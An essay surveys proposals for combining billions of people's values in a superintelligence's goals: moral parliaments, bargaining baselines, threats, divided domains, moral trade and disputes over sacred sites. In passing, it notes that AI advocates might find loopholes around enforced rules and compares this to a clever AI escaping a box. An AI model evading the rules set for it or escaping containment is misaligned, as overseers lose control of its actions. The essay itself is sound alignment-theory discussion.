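Billions of people can't negotiate in person, so each would need a delegate, an AI system or simulated representative that bargains for them. The best-known design for such a negotiation was meant for a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, suggested imagining a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be right. The delegates bargain, trade support across issues and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. Someone who gives 90% probability to egoism and 10% to total utilitarianism would mostly live selfishly, but might donate some income to research on preventing human extinction, because the utilitarian delegates would use their influence for that.

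If a simple majority won every vote, the egoists could ignore everyone else. To prevent this, Bostrom has the delegates negotiate as if a lottery will settle the vote, so that an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins, but the delegates don't know this.

Under the lottery, even a majority has a reason to bargain. Suppose 51% of the delegates support one plan and 49% another. Each side values its own plan at 10, the other side's at 0, and a compromise at 8. A majority that expects to win outright would reject the compromise. But if the delegates expect a lottery, the majority can expect only 0.51 × 10 = 5.1 from holding out for its own plan, and the minority even less, so all the delegates vote for the compromise.

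*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) works the idea out in more detail with an example about dinner. Kira can order pork pie, linguine with clams or lentil curry. She gives 40% credence to a theory that counts only human welfare, 30% to one that also counts other vertebrates, 10% to one that counts all animals, and 20% to a rule against ever eating pork. The pie is acceptable to 40 of her 100 delegates, the clams to 50 and the curry to only 30. But 60 delegates want to bargain to rule out the pie, 10 strongly object to the clams, and nobody strongly objects to the curry, so the parliament probably orders curry.

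Newberry and Ord argue that this method resists fanaticism. When someone adds up how good each theory considers an option, a theory with a tiny probability can determine the result if it implies that the stakes are enormous. In the parliament, a theory's number of delegates depends only on its probability, so higher stakes don't give it more delegates. Its delegates can only choose which issues to use their influence on.

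The parliament works worse when it handles decisions separately. Its choices can then form a cycle, as the majority votes on the stars did, and delegates can't give up something they hardly care about in return for something they care about a lot. Deciding everything in one vote solves both problems, but no human could work out the result.

It also depends on binding deals. *Intuitions of Compromise* describes a case in which the largest group favours an option that two minorities intensely dislike. A second-best option would suit both minorities, but neither votes for it, because each hopes the other will do so while it votes for its own favourite. The lottery alone doesn't prevent this, since a group always does best by voting for its favourite. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, give a similar example about a donor, Jane, who has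 two equally probable moral theories. One favours funding fertility treatment and the other favours funding contraception. If each theory directs half her money, the effects cancel out. Buying malaria nets would be better than wasting the money according to both theories, but neither will switch unless the other does too.

### From theories to people

Arbital's article on CEV later applied the parliament to people, a step that Cederborg (2023) dates to 2016 in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*. In the version he discusses, delegates for billions of extrapolated people negotiate over what kind of successor AI to build, as if a lottery will decide the outcome. They vote only once, which keeps the voting from going in circles.

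Bargaining was attractive because small groups could use most of their limited influence to protect what they care about most, such as the safety of animals.

In the original parliament, someone who is certain that a cruel moral theory is false gives it no delegates. A proposal to count everyone can't exclude a cruel person this way, so Newberry and Ord's defence against fanaticism has to work even with members the original version could have left out.

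### How a wish to harm becomes power

A hostile preference is a wish that other people suffer, held for its own sake and not as a threat. Cederborg imagines a few fanatics who regard everyone else as heretics and want a superintelligence to hurt those heretics as much as possible. The fanatics would accept a lesser punishment if it were much more likely. Since all delegates negotiate as if a lottery will decide the outcome, the heretics' delegates see a real chance of the maximum punishment. They can remove that chance only by offering the fanatics something they prefer to it.

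To see how much they might offer, let p be the fraction of people who are hostile. For everyone else, a future in which all resources go their way is worth 1, an empty future is worth 0, and a future that the hostile group controls is worth −h. A random-dictator baseline means that if talks fail, one participant, drawn by lot, decides everything. The others then expect:

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−h) = 1 − p(1 + h)

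Suppose they instead give the hostile group a fraction x of all resources, on condition that it harms nobody. They keep 1 − x, so they gain from the deal as long as x is below p(1 + h). The table shows the most they would give up.

| Hostile share of people | h = 0 | h = 10 | h = 100 | h = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 11% | everything | everything |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 10.1% | everything |
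| One in a million | 0.0001% | 0.0011% | 0.0101% | 0.1001% |

A group that makes up 1% of the population can demand everything once h reaches 99. The threshold is much lower in a small population, where one person is a larger share. A reader of Cederborg's post suggested an example in which five people, one of them a sadist, have cake and spankings to hand out. In that case, h needs to be only 4.

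These figures depend on strong simplifications. The calculation assumes that everyone outside the hostile group wants the same things, whereas Ines would also dread Marek winning the lottery. It also assumes that value rises in proportion to resources, that people judge gambles by their average result, and that everyone keeps the deal. The figures are upper limits, and how much the others actually give up depends on how much the hostile group wants to do harm. Suppose its members value harming the others ten times as much as having all the resources, and get nothing if someone else wins the lottery. With p = 1%, the lottery is worth 0.01 × 11 = 0.11 to them, so they refuse any share below 11%. With h = 100, every share from 11% up to the whole is open to negotiation. Nash's rule gives them about 12% if it counts each person separately, and 56% if it treats each of the two groups as one party.

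Fanatics who don't care about resources are worse, because only punishment will satisfy them. With p = 1% and h = 1,000, the others expect 0.99 − 10 = −9.01 from the lottery, so they would agree to a guaranteed punishment nine times as bad as the best future is good. In Cederborg's own, far more extreme example of a "lesser" punishment, the system creates and torments a quadrillion minds for each heretic, all of whom that heretic will care about deeply. He points out that the lesser punishment can be anything, as long as a clever AI can think of something far worse.

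Newberry and Ord were right that a delegate can't gain votes by exaggerating its own stakes, but the fanatics still gain because the stakes are so high for everybody else. The more a person could suffer, the more her delegate will concede to prevent it, so this parliament weakens the people it should protect.

Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note he added to Arbital's article in 2023. He described most people as having "negative skew", meaning that an enemy can do them far more harm with a given amount of resources than a friend can do them good. He wrote that if 1% of people sincerely want to create hell for the rest, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, "they can steal the entire future". He considered this more than enough reason to reject the random-dictator baseline. He added that anyone who can't reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, isn't reliably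 smart enough to implement CEV.

### Whether such people would exist

Some readers of Cederborg's post replied that real fanatics are rare, so they would have few delegates. Their rarity helps only if h isn't correspondingly large. One fanatic in a million people can't extract much when h is 100, but can demand everything when h is around a million. We don't know whether a superintelligence could create suffering that bad, but a fanatic who wanted it would have asked the superintelligence to try.

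Another reply is that future minds, unlike evolved ones, may be capable of happiness as intense as their worst suffering. In that case h would be about 1, and a hostile 1% could extract at most 2%. But this relies on people agreeing to have their minds changed this way. The fanatics' best targets would be the people who declined and everyone who cared about them.

Others expect hostility to disappear on reflection, because they think those who preach eternal torment are confused. Some of them surely are, and better information might change their minds, as it might change Ruth's. But someone who wants a murderer to suffer because he thinks murderers deserve it isn't obviously making a mistake. Cederborg's point doesn't depend on religion either, because the rule gives the most extra influence to whichever participants most want others hurt.

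The designers could also leave fanatics out. Few people would defend them, but somebody would have to define "fanatic" in a way that separates torturers from the many people who believe in punishment.

Cederborg thinks nobody is likely to build this design now that its flaw is public. He is more worried that the flaw went unnoticed for so many years, because other proposals may have flaws that nobody has noticed yet.

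### Repairing the baseline

Cederborg would keep the parliament but have it ignore most wishes about a person unless that person approves of them. Other repairs change what happens when talks fail. *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024) treats the parliament as a bargaining problem in which the designers have to choose the baseline, meaning the outcome if there is no agreement. One candidate is a lottery. Another is each person's worst available outcome, but that is no safer. Under the assumptions behind the table, Nash's rule, counting each person separately, would then give a hostile 1% exactly 11%, which was the most it could get under the lottery.

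A safer baseline is one in which nobody builds the system. Then no one faces torment if talks fail, so h no longer affects the result. If the hostile group would accept resources instead of harming others, and doesn't care how well others do, the same version of Nash's rule gives it 1% of the resources, in proportion to its size.

This baseline still favors some people over others. If nobody builds the system and people stay on Earth, Ines already has the untouched stars she wants, so Marek must offer her something in return for every star he settles. Someone with a fatal illness that only a superintelligence could cure would do so badly without a deal that they would accept almost any terms. The designers may also believe that if their project fails, another one will kill everybody. Most people would prefer nearly any deal to that, but someone who would rather see an empty universe than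 one with some suffering could drive a very hard bargain.

#### Voting only on Pareto improvements

The parliament could keep its lottery but consider only Pareto improvements on the world in which nobody builds the system. Tormenting the heretics would leave them worse off than they would be without the system, so the delegates would never vote on it.

Cederborg objects that among billions of people there would be no options left to vote on. He imagines Bob, who thinks any superintelligence that leaves heretics unpunished is unethical, and that letting an unethical AI decide the world's fate is worse than having no AI. Offering him resources won't change his mind. Dave, a heretic, strongly objects to being punished. A system that punishes Dave makes him worse off, and one that doesn't makes Bob worse off, so these two people are enough to rule out every possible system.

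A critic answered that fanatics and heretics already trade with one another, so there must be terms that each would accept. In the critic's example, nine heretics and one fanatic can share 20 new cakes. Each heretic's score is the number of cakes she gets, and the fanatic's score is the number he gets minus the total that go to heretics. If he gets 11 and each heretic gets one, he gains 11 − 9 = 2 and each heretic gains 1, so this is a Pareto improvement.

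The example shows that resentment needn't block every deal, but also that it can get the resentful person a much larger share. Nash's rule gives him 11 cakes, but would give everybody two if he didn't mind heretics eating cake. The baseline in which nobody builds anything removes the reward for wanting to inflict harm, but not the reward for hating to see others do well.

Cederborg replied that Bob differs from the cake-lover because his objection is moral and no offer would win him over. The critic put the chance that no Pareto improvement exists at only about 20%, partly because reflection might change people like Bob, and partly because the parliament could build an AI that is unable to punish and so has no duty to. Cederborg answered that Bob would object to building such an AI for the same reason. Cederborg's argument seems stronger, because it needs only two stubborn people out of eight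 billion. He also thought that leaving people out until improvements existed wouldn't help much, since those only just willing to accept a bribe would dominate the result.

#### Kosoy's bargain in two stages

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a way to stop people from gaining an advantage in bargaining through their wishes about others. Before the bargaining, the system edits each person's utility function so that it treats everyone else's experiences as already what that person would most like them to be. Kosoy calls this "denosing" because it removes people's reason to be nosy. The participants then bargain using the edited functions, with everyone's death as the baseline. The outcome becomes the baseline for a second bargain, in which they use their unedited functions.

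In the cake example, the edited fanatic cares only about his own cakes, so Nash's rule gives everyone two. When his real wishes are restored, he wants the heretics to have fewer. But that would take them below their new baseline, so they refuse, and everyone keeps two cakes.

The later bargain still allows trades that everyone welcomes. Suppose Ruth's town has a monument that Marek can't stand, his has one that she can't stand, and neither cares much about their own. They can agree to remove both. Ruth's wish that strangers keep her religion's law gets no weight until this stage, so she would have to offer them something in return for keeping the law. Kind wishes for other participants also get no weight until then, but this matters less because those participants are already bargaining for themselves.

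The edit covers only the experiences of people who take part, so a wish to create new minds and dominate them may keep its full weight. Copies also pose a problem. If a man wants to experience, in every detail, what it is like for his enemy to suffer, and the designers treat this as his own experience, he may get something very close to a suffering copy of the enemy. If they treat the copy as a participant, they deny him what he asked for. Kosoy was cautiously optimistic that a more careful definition could solve this, but hadn't found one.

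The proposal also gives up the guarantee that everyone will be better off than with no system. The fanatic scores his outcome at 2 − 18 = −16, so he would rather nobody had built the system. Giving him a veto would restore the guarantee, but it would also give him back his 11 cakes. Designers can't protect everyone from what each person counts as a loss while also refusing to reward resentment, so they have to decide whose losses count as a reason to stop.

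### Threats

The fanatics in Cederborg's example would hurt people even if they got nothing for it. Others might threaten harm only to get something in return. Forethought describes Alice, who doesn't care about animals, and Bob, who cares about them a great deal. Alice could commit to mistreating many animals unless Bob gives her resources.

Ordinary bargaining rules reward this too. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing 100 points, and both get 0 if talks fail. Nash's rule gives them 50 each. Now suppose Alice commits to an act that would take 40 points from Bob and 10 from herself if talks fail. Failure would then leave her with −10 and him with −40, so the rule gives her 65 and him 35. In 1953 Nash extended his theory to negotiations in which both sides first choose what they will do if talks fail.

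Bob's simplest defence is never to give in to threats. If Alice believes that he won't, she can only lose 10 points by threatening him, so she has no reason to do it. This doesn't help against a sincere fanatic, who would enjoy carrying out the harm. It can also fail against Alice. If she doubts that Bob will refuse and commits herself to the threat, the animals suffer.

Tobias Baumann suggested another defence in 2018, which he called a surrogate goal. Bob's delegate could come to care about preventing something harmless, such as a certain statue being painted green, as much as it cares about the animals. If painting the statue takes fewer resources than mistreating animals, Alice will threaten to do that instead. Bob may still have to make concessions, but if they fail to agree, Alice will paint the statue rather than harm any animals.

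Designers could also define the baseline as what people would do if they weren't trying to influence anybody. Alice would then leave the animals alone, and the split would go back to 50 each. This requires the system to distinguish a threat from a sincere wish. In an ordinary negotiation, Alice could pretend to hate animals, but a system that could read people's volitions accurately would detect that she gains nothing from cruelty. She might still try to make herself really hate animals before the system reads her volition, and a rule that rewards sincere hatred would give her a reason to.

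People can also lie about their baseline. If Marek's delegate claims Marek would rather die than accept less than 60% of the stars, the others may rule out every smaller offer. But if Ines's delegate makes the same claim for her, no deal remains, even though both would happily have taken half. Each gains from exaggerating a little, but the more they exaggerate, the more likely the talks are to fail.

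Forethought thinks that even a few executed threats could ruin an otherwise good future, because doing harm may take far fewer resources than making up for it. If 1% of resources went on carrying out threats, and each unit did 100 times as much harm as a unit spent well does good, the total would fall slightly below zero even if all the other resources were spent well. Decent people may also lose out when nobody carries out a threat, because they give up resources to those who threaten them and are less likely to make threats themselves. Forethought concludes that people should try hard to prevent such threats, even if this requires considerable sacrifices. It says that it hasn't studied the subject closely, and that researchers publish little about it because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

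An enforced ban on threats would be the obvious solution, but Forethought doubts that every group would agree to one, or that it would last. In the example, Alice would lose the 15 points that her threat earns her. She would want something in return for accepting the ban, and if Bob provided it, he would be giving in to her threat.

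## Dividing resources among people instead of deciding everything together

Hostile wishes and threats do so much damage in these negotiations partly because everybody has to live with one outcome. Another approach is to decide as little as possible together. Each person or group gets a domain, which is a share of space, matter or computation that they can use as they wish and trade in part with others. Suppose Ines, Marek and Ruth each get a third of the stars. Ines leaves hers untouched, Marek fills his with settlers, and Ruth offers hers to anyone who wants to live by her religion's law. This division doesn't require measuring their wishes on one scale, but someone still has to decide that the shares should be equal.

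### From communities to private universes

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known version in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He doubted that any one kind of society could be best for everyone, because people differ too much in temperament and in what they value. He began with a thought experiment in which a person can create a world by imagining it, but everyone in that world can do the same and leave for their own. If someone created a world to rule as a tyrant, everyone else would leave at once. The worlds that last are those whose members can't imagine another lasting world they would rather live in.

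Nozick thought the nearest thing to this in real life is a framework in which people can start whatever communities they like and anyone may leave. A community may be as strict as it wants with its own members, even about which books they read. Ruth could start a town under her religion's law, but she couldn't impose that law on people in the next valley. A central authority would stop communities from attacking one another, settle their disputes and protect each person's right to leave.

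Nozick knew that real people are less free than those in his test. Moving is expensive, neighbours affect one another, and people may never hear of the community that would suit them. A superintelligence could remove some of these obstacles by building new places on demand. Yampolskiy (2019) treated combining people's values as a separate step after learning what each person values. He proposed avoiding that step by giving each person a simulated universe.

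Roko (2024) proposed a similar scheme on the forum LessWrong in *The ELYSIUM Proposal*. The name stands for "Extrapolated voLitions Yielding Separate Individualized Utopias for Mankind". An AI called an Advocate represents each person and builds her utopia, and people may pool their resources to share one. A few baseline rules everywhere forbid unwanted torture, even if the torturer enjoys it, and using a utopia as a weapon. Any mind that an Advocate creates must enthusiastically consent to existing. Roko expects peace to come mainly from distance, because most human conflicts are between people who live close together, and people rarely pursue vendettas across an ocean.

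*In the Name of All That Needs Saving*, another forum essay, describes a patchwork in which people with more at stake get larger pieces. In its example, three people with equal stakes are choosing a colour for their apartment. Two want red and one wants blue. Painting everything purple would please nobody, so they should use blue for the third of the apartment where the blue voter spends most of her time, and red for the rest. This matters more in a population of billions, where a small minority would hardly change the colour of a single mixture but could still have a small patch exactly as it likes.

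Somebody has to judge the stakes, and the essay gives an example of how much can depend on that judgment. Alice and Bob share a universe with two chickens. Alice thinks a human should get ten times as much as a chicken, while Bob would give all four the same amount. Each human keeps 40% of what they receive, gives 40% to the other human, and spends 10% on their house and 10% on the chickens. The chickens keep everything they get.

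| Final share | Each human | House | Each chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's weights | 36% | 9% | 9% |
| Bob's weights | 20% | 5% | 27.5% |

Under Bob's weights, each chicken ends up with more than each human, although they started with equal shares. The same would happen among people, because those who care only about themselves would keep their own share and also receive gifts from everyone who is fond of them.

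### Trading near resources for distant ones

Giving everyone an equal share of everything is wasteful when people want different things. *Stratified Utopia*, a 2025 essay, bases its proposal on the difference between saturating and linear wants. A modest amount of resources nearly satisfies a saturating want, such as raising children, seeing friends or praying at a particular shrine. A linear want, such as the wish for as many happy people as possible, is satisfied in proportion to the resources devoted to it. According to the essay, saturating wants mostly concern places near Earth and the near future, whereas a galaxy billions of light years away serves many linear wants just as well as a nearby one.

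It therefore describes a universe arranged as a series of shells around Earth. The innermost is today's world without factory farming or extreme poverty, where people still have ordinary jobs and go to parties. Further out, people live for centuries, and beyond them are minds that run on computers. The outermost shell may contain no minds, only matter arranged to be as valuable as possible by a standard that nobody alive would recognise.

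Suppose one side puts 99% of its value on near resources and 1% on distant ones, and the other side does the reverse. The table shows how much each side gets of what it wants.

| Division | Everyday side | Large-scale side |
|---|---|---|
| Half of everything each | 0.5 × 99 + 0.5 × 1 = 50% | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 99 = 50% |
| Near resources to the everyday side, distant ones to the other | 99% | 99% |

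If the two sides start from the equal split, Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule both select the trade. Both sides can also gain if they start with unequal shares. If the large-scale side owned only a tenth of everything, it would get 10% of what it wants without trade and the everyday side would get 90%. The same division would raise both to 99%.

Marek could make many deals of this kind. Someone who wants a long life and a house by the sea would trade him her distant stars for very little. Ines wouldn't, because her wish to leave the stars untouched is also linear and concerns the same stars. If both of them care only about distant stars, an even split gives each of them 50% of what they want, and any extra star for one is a loss for the other.

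One use of resources can sometimes serve two linear wants. Forethought imagines one side that cares only about bliss and another that cares mainly about wisdom, and suggests that they could create beings who are both blissful and wise. If those beings were worth 80% of the ideal to each side, both would do better than if they split the resources in half. No such hybrid exists for Ines and Marek, because nobody can settle a star and leave it untouched. Similar views can also be hard to combine. Two people who both care most about worship, but of different gods, have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

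*Stratified Utopia* puts the chance of its own scenario at about 5%, the product of four rough guesses:

- a 75% chance that resources go to whoever values them most
- a 50% chance that both kinds of wants have comparable influence when people divide the resources
- a 45% chance that the two still want different resources by then
- a 30% chance that the division lasts

The third could fail simply because people tell their AI systems to make as much money as possible, which would turn a modest want into an unlimited one. One reader complained that the essay's author had started from an attractive future and then looked for reasons to expect it, and that a real war over the universe would probably leave one winner with everything. The author accepted the first point as fair. The example shows that two sides with such different wants needn't fight, but not that people with power will differ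 in this way.

People could instead divide the universe by time, with everyday wants taking priority everywhere for the first million years and large-scale ones after that. The essay rejects this because people whose wants can be fully met with limited resources may still care about their distant descendants. Those descendants would one day learn that someone was about to convert their planet, including its shrines, to another use.

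### Trade as a route to a very good future

In *Moral Trade*, Ord calls an exchange a moral trade if people with different moral views each come away thinking that the world is better or that they have better met their obligations. For example, someone who hates litter might start recycling if a keen recycler stops littering.

Assuming that few futures achieve most of what is possible, Forethought considers such trade the most likely route to one that does. It needs some people, though perhaps as few as one in a million, weighted by power, to find the right moral view and want to act on it. They can then buy whatever other people don't much mind giving up. A collector with a small fraction of the world's wealth could acquire most of the Roman coins that show Julius Caesar, because most owners would rather have the money. Similarly, a minority that cares about digital minds could pay everyone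 else to treat them well, if doing so is cheap.

Several conditions have to hold:

- Power is spread widely enough that somebody with the right view has some.
- Nobody carries out threats that destroy what others value.
- People keep their contracts, which a superintelligence could help to guarantee.
- The majority can't simply ban what a minority wants.
- The deal comes at the right time, because people who are already very rich may want only more galaxies, and other goods would no longer satisfy them.

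Forethought expects that, if nobody carried out threats, trade would give people with most kinds of moral view nearly everything they want. The exception is people with linear views, who value each extra unit of resources as much as the last and so compete for the same resources. There may also be many more such people in future. Someone who owned many galaxies might want thousands of blissful copies of himself, or simply more galaxies. Forethought's rough guess is that if one person in N is altruistic, altruists will make up about ten in N of those with linear wants. If one person in 1,000 were altruistic, altruists would then be about 1% of the people competing for distant stars. With equal budgets and no hybrid outcome that satisfied both them and the others, they would get about 1% of what they hoped for.

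William MacAskill, one of the essay's writers, once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. After working through these arguments, he puts it at 5% to 10%. Even by his new estimate, trade would probably leave most of the possible value unrealised.

### Goods that nobody pays for alone

Some goods matter a little to nearly everyone, but not enough for anyone to pay for them alone. Paul Christiano called these "moral public goods" in a forum post of the same name. A comment under the post quotes an example in which homelessness would end if everyone who cared about it gave $100, but nobody gives because nobody expects the others to.

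Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives an example with 10 billion people and $100 trillion. Each person's utility is

√x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g

where x is the money she spends on ordinary comforts, y is what she spends on simulated copies of herself, and g is what everyone together spends on something they all value, such as flourishing new civilisations. An extra dollar spent on copies is always worth 0.025 to her. A dollar spent on the shared good is worth five trillionths, so she would never buy it alone. But if everyone agrees to match her, each dollar she gives brings in $10 billion and is worth 0.05 to her, twice as much as a dollar spent on copies.

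| Who decides | Comforts | Copies | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person who owns everything | $400 | nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, each deciding alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people who coordinate | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

With these numbers, coordination becomes worthwhile only above 5 billion people. This gives people with selfish wants a reason to favour spreading resources widely. But it also shows a weakness in dividing the universe into independent domains, which is the arrangement in the second row.

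Voluntary contracts may not fix this. If the deal requires everyone to sign, one refusal ends it. If it requires only 90%, each person hopes to be among the other 10%, who get the shared good without contributing. Someone might even alter her own mind to stop caring about the shared good, so that nobody would expect her to contribute. Forethought concludes that a government with the power to tax is currently the best solution. Domain owners would then have to give up part of their domains to a common fund, even if they don't care about what it buys.

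Coordination could also have disappointing results. Most people today seem to give away a fixed share of their income, however much good a dollar can do. If they keep doing so, coordination won't lead them to give more. People might also agree to fund something bad, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers, or something with no value. Forethought's example of the latter is vast nature reserves in space, though Ines would disagree that they have no value. And a nationalist who values his country's benefit 100 times as much as the world's would rather coordinate with a billion compatriots than with 10 billion people worldwide.

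### Wishes about what other people do

Domains work best when people care only about what happens in their own. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen showed how hard it is to accommodate people who also care about what others do. In his example, two people, here called Ruth and Marek, have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel that British prosecutors had tried to ban. Ruth would prefer that nobody read it, but she would rather read it herself than let it corrupt Marek. Marek would enjoy reading it, but the thought of Ruth reading it would please him more.

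| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Nobody reads it | Ruth reads it | Marek reads it |
| Marek | Ruth reads it | Marek reads it | Nobody reads it |

What people read is their own business, so each person's preference decides between reading it themselves and nobody reading it. Ruth would rather nobody read it, and Marek would rather read it. But both prefer Ruth reading it to Marek reading it. Marek reading it therefore beats nobody reading it, which beats Ruth reading it, which beats Marek reading it, so whichever outcome a rule selects, another beats it.

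Sen proved that this problem extends beyond the example. No rule can always select an outcome if it must work for any preferences, follow everyone's preference when they all agree, and give at least two people the final say over at least one private choice each. A system of domains avoids the problem by dropping the requirement to follow unanimous preferences. In the example, Marek reads the book and Ruth doesn't, although both would have preferred the reverse.

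Ruth and Marek could trade, with Ruth promising to read the book and Marek promising not to. Sen objected that somebody would have to check whether they kept their promises, and that this policing would threaten their liberty. A superintelligence that already watched every domain could easily do the checking, but many people would find that worse than the original problem.

*In the Name of All That Needs Saving* proposes a gentler rule. People's wishes about parts of the universe they don't own still count, but only weakly, and only where the owners don't mind. If Marek doesn't care what colour his planets' oceans are, Ruth may decide, but she can't stop him from eating pork if he wants to. The system that divides the resources would enforce this rule, since it has to know what everyone wants anyway. Ruth gains very little from the rule, because her religion's law mostly concerns things that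 other people mind about.

Roko expected people to haggle over what rights they have in one another's utopias, and suggested letting anyone stop a computation in someone else's utopia by giving up as many resources as it uses. The system would then destroy both the resources given up and those the computation was using. Since both sides would lose resources, they would have good reason to negotiate.

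Cederborg, who had also objected to the moral parliament over wishes to harm, replied with an example. Suppose a majority owns 55% of all resources and needs very little to live as it likes. It can give up 45 percentage points to destroy the other 45%, and keep 10. Roko answered that a majority so determined would have stopped anyone from building the system. But today's majority isn't organised, and its members don't know what their Advocates would later do for them. Cederborg's objection seems decisive. If others can give up resources to destroy a domain, it doesn't protect its owner from people who hate the owner more than they need their own wealth. A simple ban on interference would be safer.

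### Places that nobody can copy

The trade of near resources for distant ones assumes that people with everyday wants can share the near ones. Sacred places such as Jerusalem, Mecca and the Ganges are the hardest to share, because a replica on another planet wouldn't be the same place. *Stratified Utopia* holds that in the best future, nobody should have to mourn the loss of something they love, but concedes that one site in Jerusalem is an exception. Some people would mourn if the Jewish Temple were never rebuilt there, and others would mourn if the Al-Aqsa Mosque were destroyed to make room for it.

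The essay offers no solution. A plausible common rule would be to keep such places out of every domain, leave them as they are, and allow changes only if all the groups with a serious claim agree. Several Christian denominations already share the Church of the Holy Sepulchre in Jerusalem in a similar way, under customs that none of them can change alone. The groups with a claim to a site could run it jointly, and whatever system guards the borders between domains could stop anyone from taking it by force. Like leaving the stars alone, this rule favours one side, because whoever's building is standing when the rule starts gets to keep it.

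Earth as a whole raises the same difficulty. A reader of the essay imagined one person who sees wild nature as full of suffering and another who would find it a kind of torture to live in an environment managed entirely by AI. The author replied that people who worry about suffering in nature usually care about its total amount, so they should care far more about distant galaxies. Someone who insisted that Earth in particular be free of suffering would be a real problem, but such people would be rare.

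### Rank

However rich everyone becomes, only one person in a hundred can be in the top 1%. If Marek and his rival each want more monuments than the other, every monument one builds gives the other a reason to build more. They could both use up whole galaxies without changing their ranking. Much of today's competition for status is over expensive things, and *Stratified Utopia* suggests that people might therefore fight over scarce places near Earth instead of cheap distant stars.

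Both rivals would gain from a binding limit on monuments, since a limit wouldn't change who is ahead. They could agree on it by contract, and the authority that enforces other contracts could enforce it. But no contract can satisfy both rivals if one of them has to be second.

A domain seems to offer a way out, because its owner can fill it with people who look up to him. Roko predicted that most humans would want this if they had the resources. He considered being in a hierarchy led by someone else a kind of harm, even to those who consent to it.

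### Minds created inside a domain

Roko's example is a man who wants to live in a volcano lair with a harem of devoted women created for him. The women agree to the arrangement, but they have no other purpose, and better lives are possible for them. Forbidding him to create them wouldn't clearly help them, because they would then never exist. Roko found no clear line between acceptable and unacceptable cases, and suggested relying on informed consent and checking how much of each mind's life is miserable.

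Cederborg gives a harsher example, again involving Bob, who thinks that an ethical AI must punish heretics such as Steve. Bob's Advocate may not torture anybody or create a mind without that mind's consent. It therefore designs OldSteve, a person whom Steve might have become in other circumstances and whom Steve regards as a version of himself. OldSteve believes that he has a duty to exist, so he consents enthusiastically. He also suffers terribly because of how his own mind works, though nobody tortures him. Bob's Advocate makes many copies of him and keeps them alive for a long time without breaking any of the rules.

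Roko suggested adding AI inspectors as powerful as the Advocates, but Cederborg had already assumed perfect enforcement of every rule. Roko also proposed a "cosmic block" that would stop Bob's Advocate from knowing that Steve exists. Cederborg answered that this would require erasing Steve from Bob's memory, along with every conversation Bob ever had about him. If everyone used such blocks, people would lose so many memories that it would be hard to work out what they wanted. A clever Advocate might still infer that Steve existed from the traces he left in other people's lives.

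Consent offers little protection here, because whoever designs a mind can also design what it will consent to. A better common rule would forbid creating any mind that suffers severely, even if it consents. Enforcing this rule would require inspecting every domain. A digital inspector like the one Bostrom and Shulman suggested could do this, reporting crimes and forgetting everything else.

Cederborg would expect the Advocates to find a way around that rule too, just as he wouldn't trust a box to hold a clever AI that wants to get out. As with the parliament, he would rather give Steve influence over which wishes about Steve an AI adopts, so that Bob's Advocate never wants to hurt Steve. That protects Steve better than any list of forbidden acts, but it does less for a newly created mind, which isn't there to object when its maker decides what to want for it.

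### Children and the right to leave

A reader of *everything is okay*, a short story set in a utopia, thought it left out the most important question: what options and restrictions there are for creating descendants. Ruth chose her religion's law, but her grandchildren would grow up under it without having chosen it. Nozick wrote that children must somehow learn what other ways of life exist, but he saw that a community might consider it essential to keep them from learning this.

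In an essay on an archipelago of self-governing communities, which Roko quoted in the discussion, the blogger Scott Alexander proposed that a central government called UniGov enforce strict laws on raising children in every community. Every child would also have to take a class, taught by a UniGov representative, that describes the other communities and explains where to go to ask to leave. Children need the class because they can't choose to stay if they have never heard of anywhere else, though Ruth may object that it undermines the upbringing she wants to give.

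*Stratified Utopia*, by contrast, proposes firewalls that keep news of the outer shells from reaching the inner ones, because people might find it hard to care about their jobs and families if they knew what was happening further out. The essay acknowledges that this may be unjust, since lives in the inner shells would be worse by most standards of welfare. As compensation, it proposes moving people to an outer shell when they die, if they would approve on reflection. But the system would then be making a decision that people could have made for themselves, much earlier, under UniGov's rule.

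The right to leave is also worth little to someone with nowhere to go. Suppose 1,000 people pool equal shares to build a community. A founder who left could take back her share, but a child born there, or a mind created there, would have none to take. UniGov or its equivalent would have to provide one. If it came from a common fund, Marek could create a million loyal minds, have them leave, and collect a million new shares. Taking the share from the domain the person leaves would prevent this, but the community would then lose land with each child who left, giving it another reason to keep its children from learning about other places.

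## How groups in direct conflict could negotiate through AI systems

Dividing the universe doesn't help two communities that want the same hill. Suppose Tomas's community has prayed for centuries at a shrine on the hilltop, and Ruth's community believes that its temple once stood on that spot and that God wants it rebuilt there. The hilltop has room for only one building, and a replica anywhere else would be worthless to either side. Each community has 10,000 adult members, some willing to fight over the site. AI systems could interview every member, draft terms, arrange payments and check that both sides keep their promises. Researchers have tried parts of this with real people.

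### Finding out what people want

If each community sends one leader, Ruth's leader will ask for the temple, Tomas's will ask for the shrine, and they will have little to discuss. Interviewing all 20,000 people gives the negotiators more interests to bargain over. Some of Ruth's neighbours may mainly want to pray on the hill at festivals. Others may care who holds the keys, whether anyone digs under the shrine, or whether the sign at the gate mentions the temple. The communities can't split the hilltop, but they can divide prayer times and keys and agree on a sign, which leaves a smaller dispute about the building.

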